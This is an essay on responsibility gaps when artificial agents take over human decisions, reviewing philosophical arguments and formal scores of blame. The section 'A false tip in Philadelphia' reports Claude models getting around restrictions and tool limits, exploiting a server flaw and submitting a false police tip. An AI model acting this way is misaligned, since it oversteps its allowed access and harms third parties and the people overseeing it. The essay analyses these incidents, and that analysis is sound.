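# Responsibility gaps: how responsibility is lost when artificial agents take over human decisions

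## What it means to be responsible for a decision

A responsibility gap arises when some form of responsibility seems called for but no person fits or fulfils it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that learning machines would behave in ways nobody could foresee or control. Later writers have extended it to many kinds of artificial agent, meaning machine systems that select or carry out actions with some independence from step-by-step human direction. The stock examples in *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a review of the debate, include autonomous weapons whose decisions nobody can fully attribute to soldiers or developers, and self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted.

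Authors do not agree on how to define a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares existing definitions and concludes that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise concepts. Part of the problem is that "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

### Causing harm and being to blame for it

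Sometimes "responsible" means only that someone caused an outcome, but moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a young child can cause harm without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility, and an adult who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect is not obviously to blame for it.

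Philosophers usually state the extra requirements as two conditions. The control condition requires that a person had suitable control over the action or outcome. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and likely results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John acted freely, he met the control condition. But blame still seems out of place if he mistook the button for a light switch or had no idea that Mary was there.

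Philosophers disagree about what exactly John must be aware of. The candidates are what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it and what he could do instead. Some require him to believe that Mary in particular might break her arm, while others accept a belief that somebody might get hurt. The usual test is looser still and requires only that the result was reasonably foreseeable, even if John did not foresee it. The choice of test matters a good deal with machines whose errors are predictable only in bulk. A manager may know that a model will get some files wrong but have no way of knowing which.

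Control also has two parts: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, and the freedom to choose how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists them separately. A clerk whose software offers a single button is causally connected to the outcome but has little freedom to choose how to act.

Even when someone has done something that is in principle wrong, three kinds of consideration can defeat blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give examples of each:

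- A justification shows that a stronger duty overrode the first one, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care.
- An excuse leaves the act wrong but lifts the blame because of something in the situation, such as coercion or innocent ignorance.
- An exemption applies to an agent who lacks the capacity to recognise and act on moral reasons, such as a small child.

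Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier failure. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame, and compare it to the case of a drunk person who has lost control but could have prevented the mishap while still sober. Philosophers disagree about how far back blame can be traced. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the earlier failure counts only if John was fully aware of where it might lead, which would excuse much ordinary carelessness. Critics of such a strict awareness requirement point to a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and seems plainly at fault.

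Arguments about automation rely heavily on indirect blame, because the people who build, buy or approve a system usually act long before it does any harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use indirect blame to deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their narrow definition, a gap exists exactly when an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting but there is no human to bear the blame. They hold that each supposed case is either an accident, for which blame was never fitting, or a wrong for which somebody is indirectly to blame. Their denial concerns only blame, so someone might still owe the victim an explanation or have neglected a duty to prevent the harm. The broader definition of a gap includes those failures too.

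### Four forms of responsibility

Passive responsibility means being blamed, asked for reasons or made to pay after something has happened. Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain goals and prevent harm, with the awareness, ability and motivation to do so. For example, a company has an active responsibility to keep its products safe, and it bears passive responsibility after a product has injured someone.

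Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide passive responsibility into three forms and add active responsibility as a fourth, with a different threat from AI to each:

- Culpability is being open to blame for wrongdoing because of what one intended, knew or controlled, and AI threatens it by making outcomes harder to predict and control, so that everyone involved in an avoidable road crash may have a legitimate excuse.
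- Moral accountability is the duty of a person to give others the reasons for what he or she did, and AI threatens it by making processes unexplainable to the very people who use them, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- Public accountability is the duty of a public body or official to explain and justify conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences, and AI threatens it by shifting discretion to technical experts, often in private companies, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise.
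- Active responsibility comes under threat when the people who design or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm from it, or lack the ability or the motivation to fulfil that duty, as with engineers who look only at the technical benefits.

In ordinary life, a person can have one of these forms of responsibility without another. A friend who arrives late owes an explanation but may deserve no blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people should want to be accountable in this everyday way, because exchanging reasons is part of understanding one's own conduct, whereas nobody wants to be culpable. A minister before a parliamentary committee is in a different position, because the committee can pass judgment and the minister may lose their job.

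One form of responsibility can also be missing while another remains. A doctor who can explain a diagnostic system well might still use it in a way that causes harm nobody could have foreseen. The doctor would then be accountable but not culpable for the harm.

Law adds liability, a legal duty to undergo punishment or pay compensation. Liability can exist without moral blame. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay for damage its product caused even if no one in the firm acted wrongly.

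### From scoring files to carrying out tasks

The term "artificial agent" implies neither consciousness nor moral standing, and it covers systems that differ greatly in how much they do. The simplest read a file and return a score or a flag, on which a person or another program then acts. Others carry out whole tasks. The OECD's post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them partly on their own, using tools where a goal requires it. It generally keeps "agentic AI" for groups of coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only systems that perform most tasks independently, though they may still depend on a person for critical decisions, and that can break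 a high-level objective such as making money into smaller goals.

For responsibility, the main difference is where the last human decision falls. With a score, somebody can stand between the output and the harm. With an agent that sends the letter or moves the money itself, the last person to decide anything may have done so days earlier and in general terms. (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks stretch "artificial agent" further, to corporations, universities and states, on the ground that people made those too.)

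### Why the machine does not take the blame

Nearly all writers on responsibility gaps assume that a machine cannot deserve blame, though for different reasons. If it could, many of the supposed gaps would close.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish minimal agents from moral agents. Minimal agents have something like beliefs and intentions and can decide and act on their own. Moral agents can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. Their working hypothesis is that autonomous machines are only minimal agents, and so are exempt from responsibility in roughly the way small children are. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that an algorithm may behave like a moral agent, but because it lacks sentience, the capacity to feel, it also lacks the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

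In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that penalties do not work on AI systems as they do on people. They leave aside whether any machine is sentient, which is hard to settle. People have a lasting, built-in dread of losing their liberty, status and bodily safety, so courts and employers can rely on it. Designers can easily make an AI system respond to incentives, but they or its operators can just as easily switch the response off or delete the memory it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson therefore compare taking faulty software offline to swatting a fly, and consider neither a punishment.

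That argument has the advantage of not depending on a theory of consciousness, but it does depend on a particular view of what blame is for. Some philosophers justify praise and blame by their effects on future conduct, so they would consider an agent a poor candidate for blame if penalties cannot reliably affect it. Others follow P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" and treat blame as a response to the good or ill will that someone has shown. They would first ask whether a machine has any will towards people.

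Some philosophers have questioned the common assumption that machines cannot be responsible. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like the fictional HAL 9000, could be morally responsible. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed calling artificial agents accountable but not responsible, so that people could correct or delete a badly behaved system without first finding someone to blame. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has goals, alternatives to choose from and control over what it does. But List does not infer that such a system can bear blame, because that also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes, for example, may choose freely without being morally responsible. List allows that AI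 systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, so the common assumption is best read as a judgment about present machines.

Whether a person is to blame for what a machine decides depends on what that person controlled and knew. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) concludes that because an AI system can bear no accountability, all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. That does not follow, because a landslide cannot bear blame either, and not every landslide is someone's fault.

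The opposite mistake is to blame the machine. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how disclaimers, terms of service and design choices can shift accountability onto users or the system itself. Schmitz and Bryson call the result an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that stays hidden because people mistake something, such as an AI system, for a moral agent.

### A benefits agency

In an invented case, a benefits agency uses a model to flag claimants whose payments should stop. A supplier trained the model and a director bought it. An analyst set the threshold, the score above which the model flags a file. A caseworker confirms 200 flags in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. A minister answers to parliament for the agency. The caseworker confirms one flag that is wrong, and a claimant loses payments they are entitled to.

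The caseworker's confirmation was plainly among the causes. It is much less clear whether the caseworker had enough control and knowledge to be held responsible. That depends on whether 2.4 minutes is long enough to check a file, whether the caseworker was free to slow down, and what the caseworker had been told about the model's errors. The analyst may have set the threshold low, believing that a person would catch the mistakes. The director may have trusted the supplier's tests, and the supplier may never have seen this agency's claimants. The difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed is called the problem of many hands, and large organisations had it long before computers. A disciplinary hearing might well blame the caseworker, and might be right to. It might also make the caseworker a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term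 for a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control.

Being responsible for a decision can mean having to explain it. When an agency stops a claimant's payments because a model flagged the file, the claimant will want to know why. The caseworker may only be able to say that the model flagged the file, which is true but is not a reason for ending anyone's income. Parliament will ask the minister why the agency decides cases this way at all. A court might also find the agency liable for the missing payments without finding anyone at fault.

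It is unclear who should have prevented it. All of these people had some opportunity to do so, most of them before the first flag appeared, and each could reasonably have expected one of the others to act. Many proposed remedies aim at meaningful human control, which requires that a system of people and machines respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that some person can fairly answer for what it does (tracing). Here the relevant reason is whether the claimant is entitled to the money. A person at this agency confirms every decision, but it remains an open question whether this achieves either tracking or tracing.

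## Blame when nobody could foresee what a learning system would do

The first argument for responsibility gaps was about culpability, or deserving blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias used examples from engineering: office elevators, a Mars rover, a robot dog, and a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsies. He concluded that machines that learn will cause a growing amount of harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody has enough control over it.

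Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His argument is stronger about blame than about liability, which does not always require fault.

### The argument from control

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person can justly bear responsibility for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
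2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator. It lists what the machine will do under which conditions, so the operator can predict the machine and use it as they decide.
3. Responsibility moves with control. The operator is responsible for what happens while the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible if it departs from the specification.
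4. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour. No manual can list in advance what it will do, so the operator loses the control that the manual used to provide.
5. The maker lacks that control too, because what the machine learns depends on places and people the maker never encounters.
6. For some of what such a machine does, then, neither the maker nor the operator deserves blame.

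The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle, which everybody knows how to use. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, Matthias holds them fully responsible. If the candle explodes, he holds the manufacturer responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Much of the article defends the fourth and fifth premises by tracing how programmers lost control over their programs. A programmer decides every line of conventional code, and anyone can inspect it, so every error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Matthias thought people could study what a network had learned only by feeding it test cases. (Researchers can now work out part of this from the network's internal workings, but not enough to predict each output.) In reinforcement learning,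 a system learns by trial and error and may keep learning while people use it. The designer then has to permit errors because they are part of how the system improves. Matthias adds that an agent that moves about on its own, physically or online, may be out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

A network can be hard to predict even if its weights never change after release. The weights of a large language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so Matthias's fourth premise is false of such a model. Applying his argument to it means relying instead on how opaque the model is and how many different situations it is used in.

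### A rover on Mars and an elevator in an office tower

In the first of Matthias's two versions of the Mars story, a technician steers the rover by remote control from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and nobody else is at fault. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

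In the second version, the rover steers itself. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to avoid ground that looks difficult. It again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was correctly written and suitable, because ground that is similarly hard to cross usually looks similar. The programmer can also reply that the decision that led to the fall relied on records the rover collected after landing.

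The second loss does not obviously differ from the first in the way Matthias needs. In both versions, competent people did reasonable work in a place where things go wrong, and both losses seem to be accidents. The reason to see a gap in the second would be that something decided to drive into the hole and nobody can answer for that decision. Much of the later debate is about whether this makes a moral difference.

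In the elevator case, a high-rise building's control system learns from the flow of passengers and keeps adjusting itself. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but the proof does not cover any particular wait. Matthias thinks statistics have the same limit. Even if 97% of elevators are known to run within 1% of their optimum, errors can still happen, so he does not think the figure helps settle who is responsible for one.

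But the manufacturer had another kind of control. An engineer could add a rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes, whatever the system has learned. To write that rule, the engineer has to realize that the system might strand someone, but does not have to predict how. Matthias could correctly answer that such rules cover only the failures somebody has thought of, but the remaining gap is smaller than the one he describes.

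He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose and sets the manufacturer's responsibility aside as a different point, but his critics have based much of their case on it.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using machines of this kind or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge. He considers the first option unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs that people could fully check. He also does not think human supervision would solve the problem. The cancer program is meant for places without a senior pathologist, and if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. He therefore says that moral practice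 and legislation must find a way to address the gap.

### Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be held responsible for the aircraft's attack.

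The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the armed forces that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the armed forces accepted that risk by using it. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the programmers determine what it does. Sparrow says blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Sparrow next considers the commander who sent the weapon out. Armies already hold commanders responsible for using weapons that sometimes miss. He thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon picks its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine whom it attacks.

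That leaves the machine, and Sparrow argues that it cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow adds the premise that killing in war is permissible only if some person can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Since nobody can be held responsible for what these weapons do, he concludes that it is wrong to use them. Giving up the machine is the option that Matthias had dismissed, and it is easier to accept for a weapon than for an elevator.

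Sparrow's treatment of the commander is open to doubt. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, denies that autonomous systems must create a gap and compares the commander to an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible for knowingly starting something that nobody could control. The chapter accepts that technology can reduce a person's share of responsibility. A soldier who kills a suspect with a working pistol is fully or almost fully responsible for the death, whereas a soldier who approves a strike because a defective drone has identified the wrong person seems less responsible. But Sparrow's argument works only if that share falls to zero, and it is hard to see why it would as long as somebody decides to launch the weapon.

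In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people who suffer or witness harm have a deep wish to find a culprit and punish them. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm, but robots are not fit objects of punishment, and their makers and programmers often do not deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a retribution gap. It could exist even if every robot accident were blameless. He worries that people may then turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in a legal system that punishes no one.

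### Gaps without learning machines

Matthias attributes the responsibility gap to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies produced such gaps before learning machines did. A large office can reach an absurd decision through a procedure that no single official designed or fully understood, and each official may have a decent excuse.

Philosophers who study organisations have discussed the same pattern. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe how a corporation can do wrong through many lapses that are each too small to warrant blame. David Copp and Philip Pettit blame the organisation itself in such cases. That is plausible if an organisation can recognise moral reasons and act on them, as many philosophers believe, but an elevator can do neither.

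The comparison therefore shows that the kind of gap Matthias describes can arise without a learning machine, though learning machines might still produce more of them. It also draws attention to the company, which is easy to miss when one asks only whether a programmer or an operator is to blame. A company can be at fault for how it tests and releases its products, even when each of its engineers has an excuse.

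### Either an accident or somebody's earlier fault

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can bear it, and they argue that these two conditions contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "reason implies can". So wherever blame is fitting, there must be somebody who can be blamed.

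This argument settles less than it seems to, because a defender of gaps has two possible replies. One is to reject the principle, because people sometimes have a reason to do what they cannot do, such as repaying a debt after losing all their money. The other is to define a gap as a situation in which blame *seems* called for but no one is a fitting target for it, which involves no contradiction. The dispute is then about whether blame is in fact called for, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have several reasons for thinking that it is not.

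One argument is that people are too quick to think someone must deserve blame for a bad outcome. A sober and careful driver may cause a terrible crash because the sun is in her eyes, and neither she nor anyone else is to blame.

In other cases somebody is to blame, but did not directly cause the harm. Someone who sabotages a car, for example, may be to blame for the crash even though another person was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks imagine an industrial plant where a mechanical failure injures a worker. The people who run the daily operations have an excuse, because checking the safety measures was not their job. The safety officers and facility managers who failed to put those measures in place are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people "enablers" and include among them the designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators of self-driving cars.

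They use the same reasoning against the worry that people could hide behind machines. Anyone who tries to escape blame by setting up a machine to do wrong is to blame for setting it up. That answer does not obviously cover a firm that never planned any wrong and only benefits when nobody can find a culprit.

Finally, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. A machine that cannot recognise moral reasons is more like a small child than a soldier, and nobody thinks there is a gap in blame when a toddler scratches a car. People may ask what the parents were doing, but that question concerns indirect blame.

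### Rival definitions

Whether gaps exist depends partly on how one defines them. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, also count a case as a gap if some people deserve blame but less than the event seems to call for. That makes gaps easier to find, because a commander might deserve a little blame for a massacre that seems to call for a great deal. List, quoted by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, similarly says that nothing guarantees that the humans behind an AI system's action will together bear as much responsibility as a person would have borne for the same action. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer nevertheless doubt that technology creates such gaps, because they think everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to deal with the new cases.

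In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) defines a gap as a case where a merely minimal agent does something and nobody is responsible for it, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. This definition contains no contradiction, so the incoherence argument does not apply to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can only object that the comparison with a human is the wrong one. Himmelreich rejects the usual argument for gaps in war because he thinks commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He argues that being in command can be enough to make a superior responsible.

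Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that people hold one another responsible in many ways, and that this practice is flexible enough to extend to new technologies. Where resentment would be out of place, it may still make sense to demand reasons or attempt correction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that responsibility disappears altogether. It is less helpful to a victim who wants to know who was at fault, since an explanation may not answer that question.

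In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed, which is close to the "control gap" that he and Hindriks consider the real danger. Many everyday cases fit the first concept. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, someone steps in chewing gum on a city street and will never find out who is to blame for dropping it. The chapter does not count this as a responsibility gap, because the culprit exists. Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, it would be an epistemic responsibility gap.

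### When the earlier choice was reasonable

Someone can be blamed indirectly for a system's mistake only if they made a wrong choice earlier, and those who argue that responsibility gaps exist can point to cases where nobody did. Suppose that a hospital's doctors miss ten cancers in every thousand scans, four of them through carelessness, and that a well-tested program misses five. It would be hard to fault anyone for switching to the program, since it halves the number of missed cancers. But four of the ten patients whose cancers the doctors missed could blame a careless doctor, while none of the five whose cancers the program misses can blame anyone.

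Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the five misses accidents, and they hold that a blameless accident, however tragic, falls within the range of acceptable risk. Someone who thinks the responsibility gap is real can reply that the program may miss a tumour that any attentive doctor would have seen, and that a patient who hears that nobody did anything wrong has some reason to feel that an answer is missing.

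Neither side thinks that the hospital should have kept the doctors or that anyone behaved badly. If blame requires wrongdoing, then Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that no blame is missing. The patient may lack something else, such as an explanation or compensation, and that could still count as a responsibility gap under the broad definition.

Most earlier choices are harder to classify than the hospital's, because the people who made them knew that harm was possible but not when or how it would happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* maintains that this knowledge is enough to make them responsible. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment and could not have known that a seizure was coming, but knew that one might and chose to drive anyway. By the same reasoning, the owner of a self-driving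 car knows, or should know, that such cars can hit cyclists, and a commander knows, or should know, that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, even if neither knows when or where it will happen.

If foreseeing the kind of accident were enough for blame, however, every motorist who ever hit a cyclist would be to blame, including the sober driver with the sun in her eyes, because every motorist knows that cars hit cyclists. The epileptic driver is different because the risk was much higher than normal and the driver could have avoided it by letting someone else drive. The chapter's conclusion is more modest than its examples suggest. The chapter uses "morally responsible" to mean that someone is a rightful candidate for punishment, which need not follow, and accepts that there may be a gap where the consequences were unforeseeable.

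A person who foresees a type of harm is obliged to weigh the risk and take reasonable precautions. They may be blameless if they do so and the harm happens anyway, but failing to foresee the particular case does not excuse them if they neglected this duty.

Blame then depends largely on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Anyone who releases a product can foresee that something may go wrong, but cannot tell from this alone what to do about it. Nor does anyone need to predict the exact harm. The manufacturer of the elevator only has to realise that a passenger might wait far too long, which is specific enough to suggest a limit on waiting times.

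### A false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of action its Claude models took on live websites and servers without anyone at the company intending it. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

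One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with generating example tasks on randomly selected webpages and performing them. On 18 July it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

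Much of this fits Matthias's argument. As far as the published accounts show, nobody at Anthropic picked the police site, wrote the tip or approved it before it was sent. The model was working without Anthropic watching, and the fault was discovered long afterwards. Other parts fit badly. If the model's weights were fixed, as is normal after release, it was not rewriting its own rules as it worked. Anthropic was also both maker and operator, so no manual transferred control from one to the other.

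Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look at the earlier choices. Somebody set up a process in which a model invented its own tasks on random live webpages and could submit forms. Many webpages contain forms, and filling one in is an obvious task. A person planning the test could have foreseen that the model would eventually send false information to a stranger, without ever thinking of a murder investigation. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. From what Fortune reported, the tip looks more like a model carrying out the kind of task the process led it to invent.

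Anthropic had thought about related risks. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 reports tests of the model's safety when working autonomously and its tendency to find shortcuts. Writing about a separate and more serious set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic identified recklessness in pursuit of a task as a recurring problem and noted that earlier system cards had described milder forms of it. None of this shows that anyone had unwanted form submissions in mind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that blocks a model if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. A test that deliberately gives a model web access seems to fall outside that description.

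In Anthropic's defence, companies have good reason to test agents on real websites, since customers will use them there. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic says the tools blocked every case it described. But tools that existed in October may not have existed in July, when the need for them may have been much less obvious. Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the risk was.

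Some precautions, however, required no new tools. Anthropic could have run the test on copies of webpages, or stopped the model from submitting forms to organisations that had not agreed to take part. Either would have prevented the false tip, and to think of them, Anthropic only had to consider that a model acting on random webpages might send something to a real person. So the tip looks more like a fault in planning the test than a responsibility gap. The company can plausibly be blamed, though not very much if the risk was small. It is harder to say whether any individual deserves blame, because the published accounts do not identify who designed or approved the task. In Veluwenkamp's revised terms, this uncertainty would be an epistemic responsibility gap.

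The cases involving link shorteners are closer to what Matthias had in mind. The fetch tool already had limits, and Claude found a way around them. If the limits were meant to control what the model could reach, then somebody had foreseen this type of problem and taken a precaution, which failed in a way they may not have expected. It would be harsh to blame them for the first such failure, but less so for another after somebody at the company had read the transcript of the first.

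## How responsibility is divided among many people and machines

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), named the problem of many hands after the many officials who contribute to what a modern state does. He rejects the two usual answers, which he thinks distort the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility falls on the person at the top, so the benefits agency's minister would be to blame for a flag they never saw. Collective responsibility falls on the whole group, so an official who objected would be blamed as much as one who didn't. Thompson would instead ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly.

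### A longer chain

With AI, there are more people to consider when assigning responsibility. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) lists some of those behind a single self-driving vehicle: software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and the user. The benefits agency's model could easily involve as many people. The supplier may have adapted a general model from another company, and a third company may have collected the data. If the model learned from the agency's old decisions, the officials who made them are also involved.

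When an agent calls other agents, the decision comes to depend on systems that no person chose. Suppose the agency replaces its model with an agent that gathers evidence. For one claimant, that agent calls a second agent, run by another firm, to match bank records, and a third to write the letter. Perhaps nobody at the agency knows that the second agent exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) warns that when agents delegate to one another, their joint behaviour can differ from what each was designed to do. It gives the hypothetical example of a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' triage rules. A patient dies, but no doctor made the decision and the developer could not have foreseen it.

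A longer chain of people and machines makes it harder to find out who did what. It is more doubtful that it also leaves each person with less responsibility, though many people assume so.

### A score for being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to measure how much responsibility each contributor has for an outcome. They start with the ordinary test of causation, under which a person caused an outcome if it would not have happened had they acted differently. The test works for an election won 6–5, because any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result. It fails when the election is won 11–0, since no single vote made a difference even though the votes together clearly caused the victory.

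Their solution is to find the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each of the six voters on the winning side scores 1. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0.

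In simple cases like these, the score is 1 divided by the smallest number of people, including the person in question, who would have had to act differently to change the outcome. The benefits agency has five parties: the supplier, the director, the analyst, the caseworker and the minister. Their scores depend on how the process works:

| How the wrong decision could have been avoided | k | Each party's score |
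|---|---|---|
| Any one party could have stopped it, and none did | 0 | 1 |
| Two parties had to object, and none did | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any single error was enough, and all five erred | 4 | 1/5 |

The number of people matters much less than how the process is structured. If any one of fifty people could have stopped the error and none did, each would still score 1. Each voter on the winning side of a 501–500 election also scores 1, six times the score of a voter in the 11–0 election.

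The agency's process, as described, is close to the top row of the table. The model had to flag the file, the flag had to pass the threshold and the caseworker had to confirm it, so a change at any of these steps would have kept the claimant's payments going. The bottom row would apply only in an unusual case, such as when five parties can each suspend payments and all do so by mistake. On this measure, an ordinary chain of approvals does not dilute responsibility.

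But "could have stopped it" covers very different situations. The caseworker could have rejected one flag, whereas the minister may have had to cancel the whole scheme to prevent the error. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern account for what people know with a second score, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle is loaded with live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

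Suppose the caseworker knows that 2% of flags are wrong but cannot tell which. The caseworker's degree of blame for confirming one flag that turns out to be wrong is 0.02. If the caseworker confirms all 200 flags in a day without reading them, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 98%, so the degree of blame for wrongly stopping at least one claimant's payments that day is about 0.98. This is almost fifty times higher because it covers harm to any claimant rather than to one particular claimant. People who set policy for thousands of files, such as the analyst and the director, can be almost certain that someone will be harmed, so it makes sense to judge them on harm to any claimant.

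The score of 1/5 in the bottom row is harder to accept as a measure of blame. A careless official would have scored 1 if everyone else had been careful, and having four careless colleagues does not seem to make the same carelessness less serious. The score is more useful for designing a process, because it shows how many people would have had to act differently.

### Outcomes that nobody could have prevented alone

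Under a stricter test, a person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the process, they could have prevented it whatever everybody else did. Naumov and Tao (2025) use this test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* and define a responsibility gap as an outcome for which no single person is responsible in this sense.

The rule for launching American Minuteman missiles illustrates how responsibility can be shared or lost. The President must give the order, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each of them could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and one officer refuses to turn the key, there is a responsibility gap, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone.

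Naumov and Tao's definition concerns the power to prevent an outcome, which is why nobody is responsible even though an officer has openly refused, odd as that sounds. They mention another formal concept, "seeing to it", for what someone did to bring an outcome about. Their definition also judges close votes differently from Chockler and Halpern's. In a 6–5 secret ballot, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, but none of them is responsible under Naumov and Tao's, because no single voter could have guaranteed a different result regardless of how the others voted.

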